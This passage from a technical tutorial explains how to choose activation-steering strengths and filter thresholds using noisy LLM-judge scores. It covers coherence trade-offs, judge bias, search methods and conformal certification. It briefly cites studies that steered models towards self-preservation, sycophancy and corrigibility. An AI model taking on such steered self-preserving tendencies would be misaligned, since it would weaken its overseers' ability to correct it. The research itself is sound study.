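"Happy" becomes more likely at first, peaks at about 32% near strength 2.25, and then declines as "ecstatic" replaces it. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of the model's choices, and this average rises with the strength. Most tokens therefore rise and then fall, and only those with the highest M keep rising. At strength 5 the model would write "ecstatic" nearly every time. The combined probability of the joyful tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, so a score for the presence of joy can't be used to detect that the text has collapsed.

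Real language models also normalise their activations to a common scale. When α is very large, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then depends only on the vector, not on the prompt.

They tested the theory on eleven language models. For each of 12 prompts, they sampled 32 completions at every strength, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each one showed the concept. The share of completions that showed the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shape, except in some cases where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated.

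*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts, found a similar trade-off in judge scores. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions. The concept score kept rising with steering strength in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell.

### A usable range and a quality budget

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The tuner first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example into mostly the same few tokens or text unrelated to the prompt. This narrows the range to search. Within that range, the tuner looks for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

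A coarse check is enough for the upper end of the range, since it only has to exclude strengths nobody would use. The budget needs more care because, if the concept score keeps rising with strength, the procedure picks the strongest setting the budget allows, and the choice depends entirely on how well the tuner measures quality. Near the top of the S-curve, more strength barely increases the behaviour but still lowers quality, so a sensible tuner would stop at the lowest strength whose behaviour score is within the margin of error of the highest.

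### Combining behaviour and coherence

Suppose a judge gives each of three steering strengths a behaviour score and a coherence score, both from 0 to 100. The arithmetic mean of the two scores is (behaviour + coherence) / 2. The harmonic mean is 2 × behaviour × coherence / (behaviour + coherence), which stays low if either score is low.

| Strength | Behaviour | Coherence | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
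|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 95 | 67.5 | 56 |
| Medium | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 72 |
| Strong | 98 | 45 | 71.5 | 62 |

Both means favour the medium strength, but the arithmetic mean favours it by only one point. The strong setting would win under the arithmetic mean if the judge overrated its coherence by slightly more than 2 points, and under the harmonic mean if the judge overrated it by more than 12.

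The harmonic mean is safer here because it separates the settings more clearly, although a judge that scores damaged text too highly inflates it more than it does the arithmetic mean. At the strong setting, one extra point of coherence raises the harmonic mean by about 0.94 points and the arithmetic mean by 0.5.

A constant bias can also change the choice when using the harmonic mean, although it wouldn't with a single score or an arithmetic mean. If the judge underrates behaviour by 19 points at every strength, the arithmetic means all fall by 9.5 points and their order doesn't change, but the medium strength's lead in harmonic mean shrinks from almost 11 points to about 3. If the judge underrates behaviour by 30 points, the strong setting has the highest harmonic mean.

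The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, because a model can get a middling score while hardly showing the behaviour. An unsteered model that scores 5 for behaviour and 98 for coherence has an arithmetic mean of 51.5 but a harmonic mean of about 10.

A coherence floor is a minimum coherence score that a setting must reach, like the fluency rule of Hundia and colleagues. With a floor of 70, the tuner again picks the medium strength. Small errors do not change this choice, but if the judge underrates the medium setting's coherence by more than 5 points, the rule excludes it and the tuner gets the weak setting, with a behaviour score of 40. The floor suits a tuner who knows the minimum quality users will accept. A tuner who wants a balance but has no definite minimum can use the harmonic mean instead. With either rule, it helps to check whether errors of the size found in the audit would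 change the choice.

### How AxBench chooses a strength

In the AxBench protocol, GPT-4o-mini rates each output 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the output's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For each concept and method, Wu, Arora and colleagues try 14 steering factors on ten instructions, pick the factor with the best average score on five of them, and report its score on the other five. The steering strength is this factor multiplied by the concept's largest activation in a separate data set, which makes factors easier to compare across concepts.

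Holding out five instructions prevents the winner's curse from inflating the reported score, but the chosen factor may still be a poor one, because five outputs per factor are too few to choose reliably. An output rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction-following and 1 for fluency scores 1.5, the harmonic mean. If the judge lowers the fluency rating to 0, the output scores 0 and the average over five outputs falls by 0.3. This drop is larger than 0.24, the average score for difference-of-means steering across the benchmark's models and layers. The judge also ran at temperature 1, which adds random error. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of this noise when comparing methods, but someone tuning one concept needs more prompts. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the five-and-five split and the harmonic mean for larger models.

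The result can also depend on whether the tuner combines the scores before or after averaging over outputs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the AxBench ratings for each output, then averages the results over the outputs. Suppose half of the outputs get 2 for concept and 0 for fluency, and the other half get 0 and 2. Both ratings average 1, so the harmonic mean of the averages is 1, although no output is both fluent and on the concept. Taking the harmonic mean for each output first correctly gives 0. For an arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference.

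### Judge errors at high strengths

In an example from Hundia and colleagues, a judge gave damaged text a positive behaviour score. They steered Gemma 2 9B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and asked whether it would agree to a change in its conversational style. At strength 2, the reply was fluent and scored +5 for behaviour on a scale from −5 to +5. At strength 10, the reply opened with agreement and then kept repeating almost the same question. It still scored +3 for behaviour, but 0 out of 2 for fluency.

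On a scale from 0 to 1, that +3 becomes 0.8, while the unsteered model averaged 0.59 for corrigibility. By the behaviour score alone, steering the model into a useless loop looks like an improvement. The judge's score is defensible, since the reply does express willingness and the instructions covered nothing else. It is an error only for the tuner's purposes, because the tuner wants a usable reply.

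The study's fluency filter is meant to remove such cases, and its exact cutoff may matter little. In most combinations of layer and strength, either fewer than 4 of the 32 replies were non-fluent or a large majority were. Hundia and colleagues saw this when they inspected the outputs, but they did not formally test other cutoffs.

Coherence scores can also penalise the intended behaviour. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* reports scores for replies from an unsteered Gemma 3 27B that was prompted to show each behaviour. Gemma 3 12B was the judge. Professional replies averaged 92 out of 100 for coherence, sycophantic ones 60, self-deprecating ones 48 and apathetic ones 46. The judge's instructions reserve 100 for answers that show a clear understanding of the question, and an apathetic reply probably shows little understanding. A coherence floor of 70 would reject ordinary apathetic text even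 if steering had done no damage. The tuner can avoid this by setting the floor relative to the scores of prompted replies that show the same behaviour.

To check how much the choice of judge matters, the same study used GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to rescore 88,000 responses that Gemma 3 12B had already scored. The responses covered 39 combinations of layer and strength for each of 20 concepts, plus prompted replies. The average behaviour score was 59 with Gemma, 48 with GPT-4.1 mini and 40 with Nova. The judges still largely agreed on which settings produced more of the behaviour, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94.

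The judges agreed less on the best setting. For this check, the researchers multiplied behaviour by coherence instead of averaging them. All three judges picked the same combination for 9 of the 20 concepts, two agreed for 7, and each picked a different one for 4. The judges' best scores for each concept were still closely correlated, so several combinations may score nearly as well as the best one, in which case the disagreements matter little. As with any panel, though, agreement among the judges cannot replace reference labels at high strengths.

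### Using geometry to shorten the search

Two studies reduce the number of runs by predicting from the model's activations which layers are worth trying, but the tuner still has to search over strengths.

Hundia and colleagues use the discriminability index d′, which compares the activations of training examples that show the behaviour with those of examples that don't. Each example's activations become a single number, its position along the steering direction, scaled so that the two groups average +1 and −1. Then

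d′ = 2 / √(average variance of the two groups)

With a standard deviation of 0.65 in both groups, d′ is about 3.1. A higher value means the groups overlap less. Computing d′ requires no extra runs, because the tuner already has these activations from building the vector.

Testing all five strengths only at the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs instead of 110, and testing them at the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15. With 32 replies per run, the three-layer search needs 480 replies instead of 3,520. In open-ended writing, with vectors averaged over all the tokens of a response, the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, and the top three layers by d′ achieved 100%. With vectors taken only from the last token, these figures fell to 33% and 90%. The method clearly failed in some cases. For example, when steering Llama 3.1 8B towards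 self-preservation, the top three layers by d′ reached a score of 0.50, compared with 0.76 for the best layer.

The judge that scored the settings also measured these improvements, so the percentages don't show that the chosen settings were good. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because they use a fixed answer key to determine whether steering worked. In those results, the top layer achieved a median of 83% of the best improvement, and the top three achieved 97%.

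*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* instead selects layers by the agreement between directions. For each layer, the researchers compute 500 differences between activations with and without the concept, taken just before the model starts to write. They average the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) over all pairs of differences. The search covers only the 15 layers with the highest average and uses a form of Bayesian optimisation, in which earlier results guide the next trial.

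This restriction reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found from 13.7 to 8.2, and the final score hardly changed on average. But a tuner doesn't know the best score in advance and can't tell when the search has reached 95% of it, so the restriction shortens the search only if the tuner plans fewer trials from the start. It also noticeably lowered the score for 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In most of these cases, the layers that looked best just before writing differed from those that looked best during it, which the tuner can check before steering.

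| | Hundia and colleagues | *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* |
|---|---|---|
| Layers left to search | 1 or 3 of 22 | 15 |
| Strengths available at each layer | 5 | 9 |
| Saving | 5 or 15 runs instead of 110 | 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to reach 95% of the best score found |
| Prompts used to compare settings | 32 open-ended or 50 multiple-choice | 100 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini (open-ended only) | Gemma 3 12B |
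| Check with other judges | None | GPT-4.1 mini and Nova 2 Lite |

### Signals that need no judge

Some signs of degeneration can be measured without a judge, from either the text or the model's token probabilities. These measurements take little compute and avoid the judge's tendency to score broken text too leniently, but each can miss some kinds of damage.

| Signal | What to compute | Warning sign | What it can miss |
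|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Share of four-word sequences that already appeared in the same output | A sharp rise over the unsteered model | Fluent text that ignores the question |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over next tokens | A sharp fall | Varied nonsense |
| Divergence between prompts | How much next-token probabilities differ between unrelated prompts | A fall towards zero | Damage while the model still responds to the prompt |
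| Cross-entropy | How poorly the steered model predicts ordinary text | An increase beyond the budget | Faults that appear only in the model's own writing |

A repetition measure would catch the looping corrigibility reply. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use two signs of degeneration to mark the end of the usable range. Probability becomes concentrated on a few tokens, which corresponds to entropy, and the output no longer depends on the prompt, which corresponds to divergence.

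They study cross-entropy in the most detail. For small strengths, they show that it increases by approximately

½ × average variance of M × α²

The variance of M describes how unevenly steering affects the tokens the model would normally choose. Doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples the damage. Some damage is unavoidable because the variance is positive whenever steering changes the output. Tests on a million tokens of web text confirmed that damage follows a U-shaped curve around zero strength.

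The tuner should measure the increase in cross-entropy at every strength under serious consideration. Extrapolating from one low strength to find where the budget runs out can give a very inaccurate answer. In the three-token example, the formula gives an increase of 0.015 at strength 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.018, but at strength 2 it gives 0.24, less than half the exact value of 0.53. In real models, cross-entropy also levels off once the output no longer depends on the prompt, so two strengths that are both far too high can have similar cross-entropy.

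Before relying on any of these signals, the tuner needs to check that it tracks quality for the concept being steered. People rate outputs from several strengths without knowing the strength, and the tuner compares their ratings with the signal. The comparison should focus on neighbouring strengths, because almost any signal can separate good text from gibberish. If the ratings start to fall at strength 4 but repetition only jumps at strength 7, the tuner can use repetition to find the end of the usable range but not to enforce a quality budget. Prompted text that shows the same behaviour is a useful control. A model playing an obsessive character may repeat itself a lot even without steering, so a repetition limit would penalise the behaviour as well as the damage.

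Measuring the behaviour itself without a judge is harder. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an output's position along the steering direction shows if steering has worked. On multiple-choice questions, position was an almost perfect indicator for three behaviours, with correlations between 0.92 and 1, but was close to chance for sycophancy and self-preservation. In open-ended writing, where tuners most need a judge, the results varied widely between behaviours and models, so the method is not a general substitute for one there.

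### When one strength is not enough

A strength chosen for one concept or layer should not be reused for another. In the examples from Hundia and colleagues, steering Gemma 2 9B at strength 10 produced the looping reply when applied at layer 25 towards corrigibility, but a reply with top scores for both behaviour and fluency when applied at layer 21 towards self-preservation. The strength only multiplies the vector, and vectors differ in length and in how strongly they affect the model.

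The best strength can also differ between prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and suggest adapting the strength to each prompt. In the three-token example, the joyful tokens reach a combined probability of 50% at a strength of about 1.8. If a sombre prompt makes both ten times less likely before steering, reaching 50% takes a strength of about 3.3. Using 3.3 on the original prompt would make "ecstatic" 69% of the output.

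The tuner can plot behaviour and coherence against strength separately for each type of prompt. One strength is enough if it gives acceptable behaviour and coherence for every type. If answers to factual questions become incoherent at strength 3 and creative prompts show no effect below 4, each type needs its own strength and its own reference labels. Choosing a strength for each individual prompt from its judge scores is riskier, because the random errors in the scores no longer average out over many prompts.

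Sometimes the direction of the vector is the problem. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* measures how much a concept's direction varies between questions using concept granularity, the ratio of the similarity of directions within the same question to their similarity across all questions. A high value means the direction changes from one question to the next, so the averaged vector is a compromise. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and to reach lower best scores (−0.46). For these concepts, varying the strength by prompt may help less than using a different vector for each type of question.

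## Searching over settings with a limited number of noisy scores

After choosing what to score, the tuner has a limited number of judge calls and must decide which settings to try, how many prompts to use at each setting, and how often to score each answer.

### Splitting the random error into parts

The mean score at a setting varies from run to run for three reasons. Some prompts are harder than others, the model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and the judge may score the same answer differently. With m prompts, g answers per prompt and r scores per answer, the variance of the mean is

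prompt variance/m + generation variance/(m × g) + judge variance/(m × g × r)

Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, while repeated judging shrinks only the last. The table compares three ways to allocate 400 judge calls when scores range from 0 to 100, the prompt variance is 400, and the judge variance is 100.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Scores per answer | Standard error, generation variance 0 | Standard error, generation variance 100 |
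|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Using 400 prompts once each nearly halves the standard error for the same number of judge calls, but it requires more answers from the model. If there is no generation variance, scoring every answer twice is a better use of money only if another prompt and answer cost more than eight times as much as a judge call. Repeated scoring also makes sense when the tuner has run out of suitable prompts.

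A small pilot can estimate these variances. If the judge scores each answer twice, half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the judge variance. The variance of the prompts' average scores overstates the prompt variance, because each average contains judge noise. If the averages have a variance of 450 and the judge variance is 100, the corrected estimate is 450 − 100/2 = 400. With only one answer per prompt, this estimate also includes the generation variance.

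Judge scores also vary with the wording of the judge's instructions, which repeated calls with one wording cannot reveal. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this variation by having judges compare pairs of answers under many rewordings and subtracting call noise in a similar way. When they lowered the temperature of the judge Qwen 3.6 27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same instructions disagreed fell from about 35% to under 1%, but the verdicts' dependence on wording rose almost fivefold. Consistent verdicts across repeated calls may therefore just reflect the quirks of one wording. Using several wordings across the prompts averages out some of this effect, provided each prompt keeps the same wording at every setting.

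*CyclicJudge* similarly rotates a panel of judges across the items, which costs no more per item than using one judge. At every budget, this gave the lowest variance of the allocations tested, because the differences between the judges cancel out.

### Giving more calls to the answers that need them

Judges score some answers more consistently than others, so scoring every answer equally often wastes calls. Saha and colleagues propose a rule called ROBIN, which sends each new call to the answer with the highest ratio of judge variance to calls so far. Because the variances are unknown in practice, a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, first scores every answer the same number of times, then applies the rule with cautious upper estimates of the variances.

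They tested both on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, by drawing each simulated call from 30 stored judge scores. With GPT-4.1 nano rating helpfulness, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error on any answer was 0.27 points after 50,000 calls. Equal allocation's largest error was 0.41 points after 50,000 calls and 0.29 after 100,000, so ROBIN-HOOD needed about half as many calls to reach a similar error.

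A tuner comparing settings will gain much less, because the mean over all answers matters more than the worst error on any one of them. For the mean, the best number of calls per answer is proportional to the judge's standard deviation on that answer rather than its variance. Suppose the judge's standard deviation is 2 on half of 100 answers and 14 on the other half, so the average variance is still 100. Scoring each answer in the first half once and each in the second half seven times reduces the judge's part of the variance from 0.25 to 0.16. The prompt part is still 4, so the standard error only falls from 2.06 to 2.04.

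ROBIN-HOOD also used about 20 calls on every answer as a warm-up before it began to adapt. In one test, a shorter warm-up removed its advantage at 50,000 calls. It suits cases where each answer's own score matters, such as building a test set for best-of-N.

### Scoring the same prompts at every setting

If two settings get different prompts, one may score higher simply because its prompts were easier. Using the same prompts removes this, since a prompt's difficulty largely cancels when the tuner subtracts one setting's score from the other's. What remains is the paired variance, the variance of that difference across prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level,

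prompts needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × paired variance / difference²

If two settings get different yes-or-no verdicts on about a tenth of the prompts, the paired variance is about 0.1. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points then takes 7.84 × 0.1/0.05², or about 314 prompts, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,960.

The same formula works for scores from 0 to 100. In the example with no generation variance, a single score has a variance of 500. With separate prompts, the difference between settings therefore has a variance of 1,000, and detecting a 5-point gap takes 314 prompts for each setting. If the settings share prompts, and 350 of the 400 in prompt variance comes from difficulty that affects both equally, the paired variance is 2 × (50 + 100) = 300, and 94 prompts are enough.

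Using the same prompts for every setting makes judge noise a larger share of the remaining noise, which weakens the case against repeated scoring. Here, scoring each answer twice is better when another prompt and its answer cost more than one judge call. If judge calls are the only cost, new prompts are still better.

### A coarse grid, refined near the peak

A grid is usually enough for one parameter with a limited range. The tuner scores a few widely spaced settings on the same prompts, then adds settings around the best one. The grid must be fine enough not to miss a narrow peak.

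In the worked example, the true best steering strength is 4, but the judge's error rises by 3 points for each unit of strength. At strengths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the expected judge scores are 31, 55, 67, 67, 55 and 31. The next step is to score strengths 3, 5 and 7.

Telling neighbouring strengths apart is expensive. The judge's scores for strengths 4 and 5 differ by 1.5 points, which takes about 1,050 shared prompts to detect at a paired variance of 300. A curve fitted through several settings uses the data better. For three equally spaced settings, a parabola has its peak at

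middle setting + (spacing/2) × (right score − left score) / (2 × middle score − left score − right score)

With the scores at settings 2, 4 and 6, this gives 4 + 1 × 12/12 = 5. The fit should include only settings near the peak, because a parabola fits poorly where the text suddenly collapses.

### Dropping clearly worse settings

When there are many candidates and no reason to expect a smooth curve, such as a list of layer and strength combinations, the tuner can eliminate them in rounds:

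1. Score every remaining setting on the same new batch of prompts.
2. Find the leader, and compute every other setting's average difference from it over all batches so far.
3. Drop the settings that trail by more than a chosen margin of error.
4. Repeat until one setting is left or the budget runs out.

The margin has to be wider than in a single test, because every comparison in every round could drop the best setting by bad luck. With 11 settings and three rounds, a margin of three standard errors keeps the chance of dropping the judge's best setting to about 4%.

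Suppose the candidates are the 11 whole-number strengths, with a paired variance of 300. After 50 prompts the margin is about 7.3 points. Strengths 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 trail strength 5, which the judge scores highest, by at least 13.5 points on average, so nearly all of them will drop out. After 200 prompts the margin is 3.7 points, and strengths 3 and 7, which trail by 6, will usually drop out too. This takes about 1,300 scores, compared with 2,200 for scoring all 11 strengths on 200 prompts. Strengths 4, 5 and 6 remain, but their average judge scores differ too little to justify the many extra scores needed to separate them.

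The true best strength survives here because the drift is mild. If the judge's error rose by 9 points per unit of strength, the judge would score strength 7 highest, 13.5 points above strength 4, and the search would probably discard the best setting in the first round. To guard against this, the tuner can add the largest plausible difference in bias to the margin.

### Probabilistic bisection for a single crossing

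Sometimes the tuner wants the setting at which a score crosses a target instead of the one with the highest score. The strongest steering that a quality budget allows is an example. If quality falls steadily with strength, ordinary bisection would test the midpoint of the range, discard one half, and repeat. With noisy scores, a single misleading result would discard the half that contains the answer. Probabilistic bisection lowers the probability of that half instead of discarding it. For a score that falls as strength rises, the steps are:

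1. Give every strength in the range the same probability of being the crossing.
2. Score a batch of outputs at the median, the strength with half the probability on either side.
3. If the batch's mean is above the target, give the stronger side a total probability of p and the weaker side 1 − p. If it is below, do the reverse. Here p is the assumed chance that a batch points in the right direction.
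4. Repeat, and report the final median.

With a range from 0 to 10 and p = 0.7, the first test is at strength 5. If the mean is above the target, the next test is at about 6.4. If that mean is below the target, the third test is at about 5.4. Later results can correct an early mistake.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used this method to study how models recover from steering in the middle of an answer. They steered models towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions in an answer about probability, and counted how often the model interrupted itself and returned to the question. Models recover in this way only at intermediate strengths, so for each steering direction they looked for the strength at which Claude 4.5 Haiku, the judge, gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. Unsteered answers averaged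 between 88 and 92.

Exact calibration was difficult because most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. In the main run with Llama 3.3 70B, first attempts averaged 26.3 instead of the target of 30. Batch size also matters when scores are split this way. Suppose on-topic answers score 90 and derailed ones 0. The mean is 30 when a third of the answers are on topic, but two thirds of single scores are then below 30. A search that tested one answer at a time would settle where half the answers are on topic, with a mean of 45. Comparing the mean of a larger batch with the target largely avoids this error.

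Calibrating each direction separately still helped. Llama restarted its answer in 7.4% of cases in the main run. In a sweep that applied the same ten strengths to every direction, the highest rate was 2.7%, because a strength that was right for one direction was too weak or too strong for another. A grid search can also give imprecise estimates when the outcome is rare. Each strength in the sweep had about 226 answers, so the peak rate of successful recovery, 1.0%, corresponds to roughly two answers, and the exact strength that produces it is uncertain.

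Bisection needs a score that crosses the target only once. A concept score that rises with strength and then falls as the text breaks down may cross it twice, and the search could end at either point. Constant bias in the judge also shifts the result of bisection, although it does not change which setting scores highest. If the quality score falls by 20 points per unit of strength and the judge scores 10 points too high, the search ends at a strength half a unit too high.

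### Bayesian optimisation for several parameters

Grids grow quickly with the number of parameters. Five values for each of five parameters make 3,125 combinations. Bayesian optimisation tries far fewer by predicting the scores of untested combinations from those already tested:

1. Score a spread of starting points.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores.
3. Choose the next combination with a rule that values both a high prediction and high uncertainty.
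4. Score it, refit the model, and repeat.
5. Select the combination with the highest predicted score, not the highest score observed.

A common rule in the third step is expected improvement, the average amount by which a combination would beat the best score so far, counting a shortfall as zero. If the best score so far is 70, a combination predicted to score 71 with a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of about 1.1. One predicted to score 68 with a standard deviation of 6 has an expected improvement of about 1.5, so the search tries the less certain option.

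With judge scores, the model needs a noise term to account for how much of a score's deviation may be luck. Suppose the model expects a score of 60 at some combination, with a standard deviation of 10, and the measured score is 75. Without a noise term, the prediction becomes 75. If the 75 comes from a single output with a variance of 500, the prediction should rise only to 62.5. If it is the mean of 50 such outputs, the prediction should rise to 73.6. Without the noise term, the search concentrates on combinations that scored high by luck. Even with it, the best observed score tends to be too high.

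*Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined five steering vectors and searched for a weight between −2 and 2 for each. For reasoning tasks, the vectors represented personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness. Each search scored 50 starting points, then 350 combinations chosen by expected improvement. Across nine tasks and three models, the final combination beat the unsteered model in all 27 cases, by an average of 8.2%.

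The objective in that study rewarded a higher probability of the correct answer on a few labelled examples that the model had got wrong, and heavily penalised any harm to examples it had got right. It did not use a judge's score, and repeating the measurement gives essentially the same result, so the search had little random error. Its main risk was overfitting to the small set of examples. If a judge scored 50 outputs per combination, the same 400 evaluations would take 20,000 calls. The steering also reduced accuracy on grammar tests by an average of 2.4%, an effect that the objective did not include.

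An experiment that steered Llama 3.1 8B towards mentioning the Eiffel Tower used the same approach with a noisy judge. As in AxBench, the objective was the harmonic mean of three judge ratings. The first sweep varied only the steering strength, and the scores were still very noisy with 50 prompts at each value. Useful strengths lay in a narrow band around half the typical size of the layer's activations.

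The experiment then used Bayesian optimisation to set two and later eight strengths at once. Each trial scored one answer to one prompt, and the optimiser relied on its noise term to combine the scores. Every fifth trial rescored the point the optimiser predicted to be best. Many answers had a harmonic mean of zero, which gives the search no direction, so the objective then included a small penalty for repetition and for text that was improbable under the unsteered model. On separate prompts, steering eight features was only slightly better than steering one. The results don't show whether the extra features were redundant or the search missed the best combination.

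Single-prompt trials cover more combinations for the same money but lose the advantage of shared prompts. When the combinations have similar scores, it is safer to finish by comparing the top few on the same large set of prompts.

### What the search converges on

These methods average out random error but don't remove the judge's bias, so with enough scores they converge on the judge's optimum rather than the true one. In the worked example, a refined grid, elimination and Bayesian optimisation would all settle on strength 5, although the best strength is 4.

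This also limits how much it helps to make the judge scores more precise. In the audit example, 100 labels at each setting left a standard error of 2.8 points in the difference in bias between two settings. If the judged difference has a standard error of 1 point, the corrected difference has a standard error of 3.0 points. Four times as many judge calls would reduce that to 2.9, while twice as many labels would reduce it to 2.2.

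Ao and colleagues build the labels into the search. Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, resembles elimination in that it concentrates on the leading configurations and stops when their confidence intervals separate. After each judge score, it decides with a known probability whether to ask an expert as well. As in prediction-powered inference, the estimate for a configuration is its mean judge score plus an average correction. An output that no expert checked adds zero to that correction, and a checked one adds

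(expert score − judge score) / probability of checking

If the judge scores an output 0.8, the expert scores it 0.6 and the probability of a check was 0.25, the output adds (0.6 − 0.8) / 0.25 = −0.8 to the correction, because it represents four similar outputs. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average even though the algorithm checks some kinds of output more often than others. The algorithm's confidence intervals account for repeated looks at the data, so the search can stop early without losing its guarantee.

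The algorithm requests more expert checks for the configurations and outputs where the judge has been least reliable. In simulations, this roughly halved the total cost compared with checking all outputs at the same rate. On a task of classifying customer-support tickets, the search found the best model in all 40 trials and reduced the cost of expert checks by 90%. Ao and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when experts answer late, and that late answers postpone the decision by no more than the longest delay.

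## Setting a threshold that keeps a true error rate below a limit

The goal of a search is to find the highest-scoring setting, but a threshold usually has to satisfy a limit, for example that at most 10% of the answers users receive are wrong. Even a constant bias in the judge therefore matters when setting a threshold.

Suppose a filter gives each output a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the system accepts outputs that score at or above a threshold. For the rest, it blocks the output, abstains (tells the user that it has no answer), or escalates to a person or a stronger model. The statistics are the same in all three cases. The tuner usually wants the lowest threshold that keeps the true error rate below the limit, because a lower threshold accepts more outputs and leaves fewer blocked or waiting for review.

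A limit can apply to the error rate among accepted outputs or to the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong. If the system accepts 400 of 1,000 outputs and 20 of those 400 are wrong, the first rate is 5% and the second is 2%. Users who see only accepted outputs experience the first rate. The methods below differ in which rate they control.

### Testing thresholds from strict to lax

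The obvious method is to label a sample of outputs, calculate the error rate at each threshold, and take the laxest threshold that stays below the limit. The winner's curse makes this unreliable. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, instead run a statistical test on each threshold. The test presumes that the true error rate is above the limit, and it certifies the threshold only if the labels would be very unlikely in that case. With reference labels, the steps are:

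1. Before looking at the labels, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to laxest.
2. At the strictest one, count the labelled outputs that the filter accepts and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the chance of so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
4. If this chance is at most 5%, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.
5. Use the laxest certified threshold.

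The table shows an example with a limit of 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% | Certified |
| 0.90 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 0.4% | Certified |
| 0.80 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 14% | Fails, so the scan stops |
| 0.70 | 400 | 29 | 7.25% | 4% | Not tested |

The tuner uses 0.90. A threshold of 0.70 would have passed on its own, but the scan stops at the first failure to limit the overall chance of certifying a bad threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is too high, to 5%. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the tuner tested every threshold and used any that passed, each bad threshold would have its own 5% chance of passing. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of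 thresholds, also limits the overall chance to 5% but is stricter. With 20 candidates, each would have to pass at 0.25%, and only 0.95 would pass in the example.

This argument doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens. If the rate goes up and down, the scan may stop too early, but its certificates remain valid. The method therefore also works for parameters such as steering strength. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that starts the scan at several points and divides the 5% among them, which helps when the tuner doesn't know where the good settings lie. All versions need a labeled random sample of the outputs the system will handle, and a testing order that doesn't depend on those labels.

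### How many labels a certificate takes

The chances in the table come from the binomial distribution, which applies when each output is simply right or wrong. For errors on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of names that a model extracts wrongly from a document, the tuner needs a more general bound. Hoeffding's inequality is a common choice. In the form that Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses, a threshold passes if

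observed error rate + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) ≤ limit

where n is the number of accepted outputs with labels and δ is the permitted chance of a mistake. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2 × gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the observed rate and the limit. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence after observing 3%, the tuner needs ln(40)/(2 × 0.07²), or 377 accepted outputs with labels.

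| Observed error rate (limit 10%) | Labels needed, Hoeffding | Labels needed, binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 377 | about 67 |
| 5% | 738 | about 120 |
| 8% | 4,612 | about 640 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires many labels because it allows for the most variable errors possible, while a yes-or-no error that occurs 3% of the time varies much less. The binomial test is the better choice for right-or-wrong outputs, and it saves the most labels when the limit is strict. Certifying a 2% limit with no observed errors takes 149 labels with the binomial test and 4,612 with Hoeffding's inequality.

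Only accepted outputs count towards these totals. If the threshold accepts 40% of outputs, a random sample needs about 940 labelled outputs to include 377 accepted ones. The tuner can avoid much of the labelling of rejected outputs by running the filter first and labelling only outputs that the most lenient candidate threshold would accept.

### Control on average and control with high probability

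*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) presents a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. It chooses the laxest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here an error is an output that is accepted and wrong, and n counts all labelled outputs, accepted or not. The added 1 treats the next, unseen output as an error. With 300 labels and a limit of 10%, the rule permits 29 errors, since 30/301 is just under 10%.

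The guarantee is an error rate of at most 10% on average. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this average is over both the next output and the random choice of calibration data. If many teams each calibrated a filter on their own 300 labels, their true error rates would average no more than 10%. But with finely graded scores, nearly half of the teams would have a true error rate above 10%, and about one in twenty would exceed 13%.

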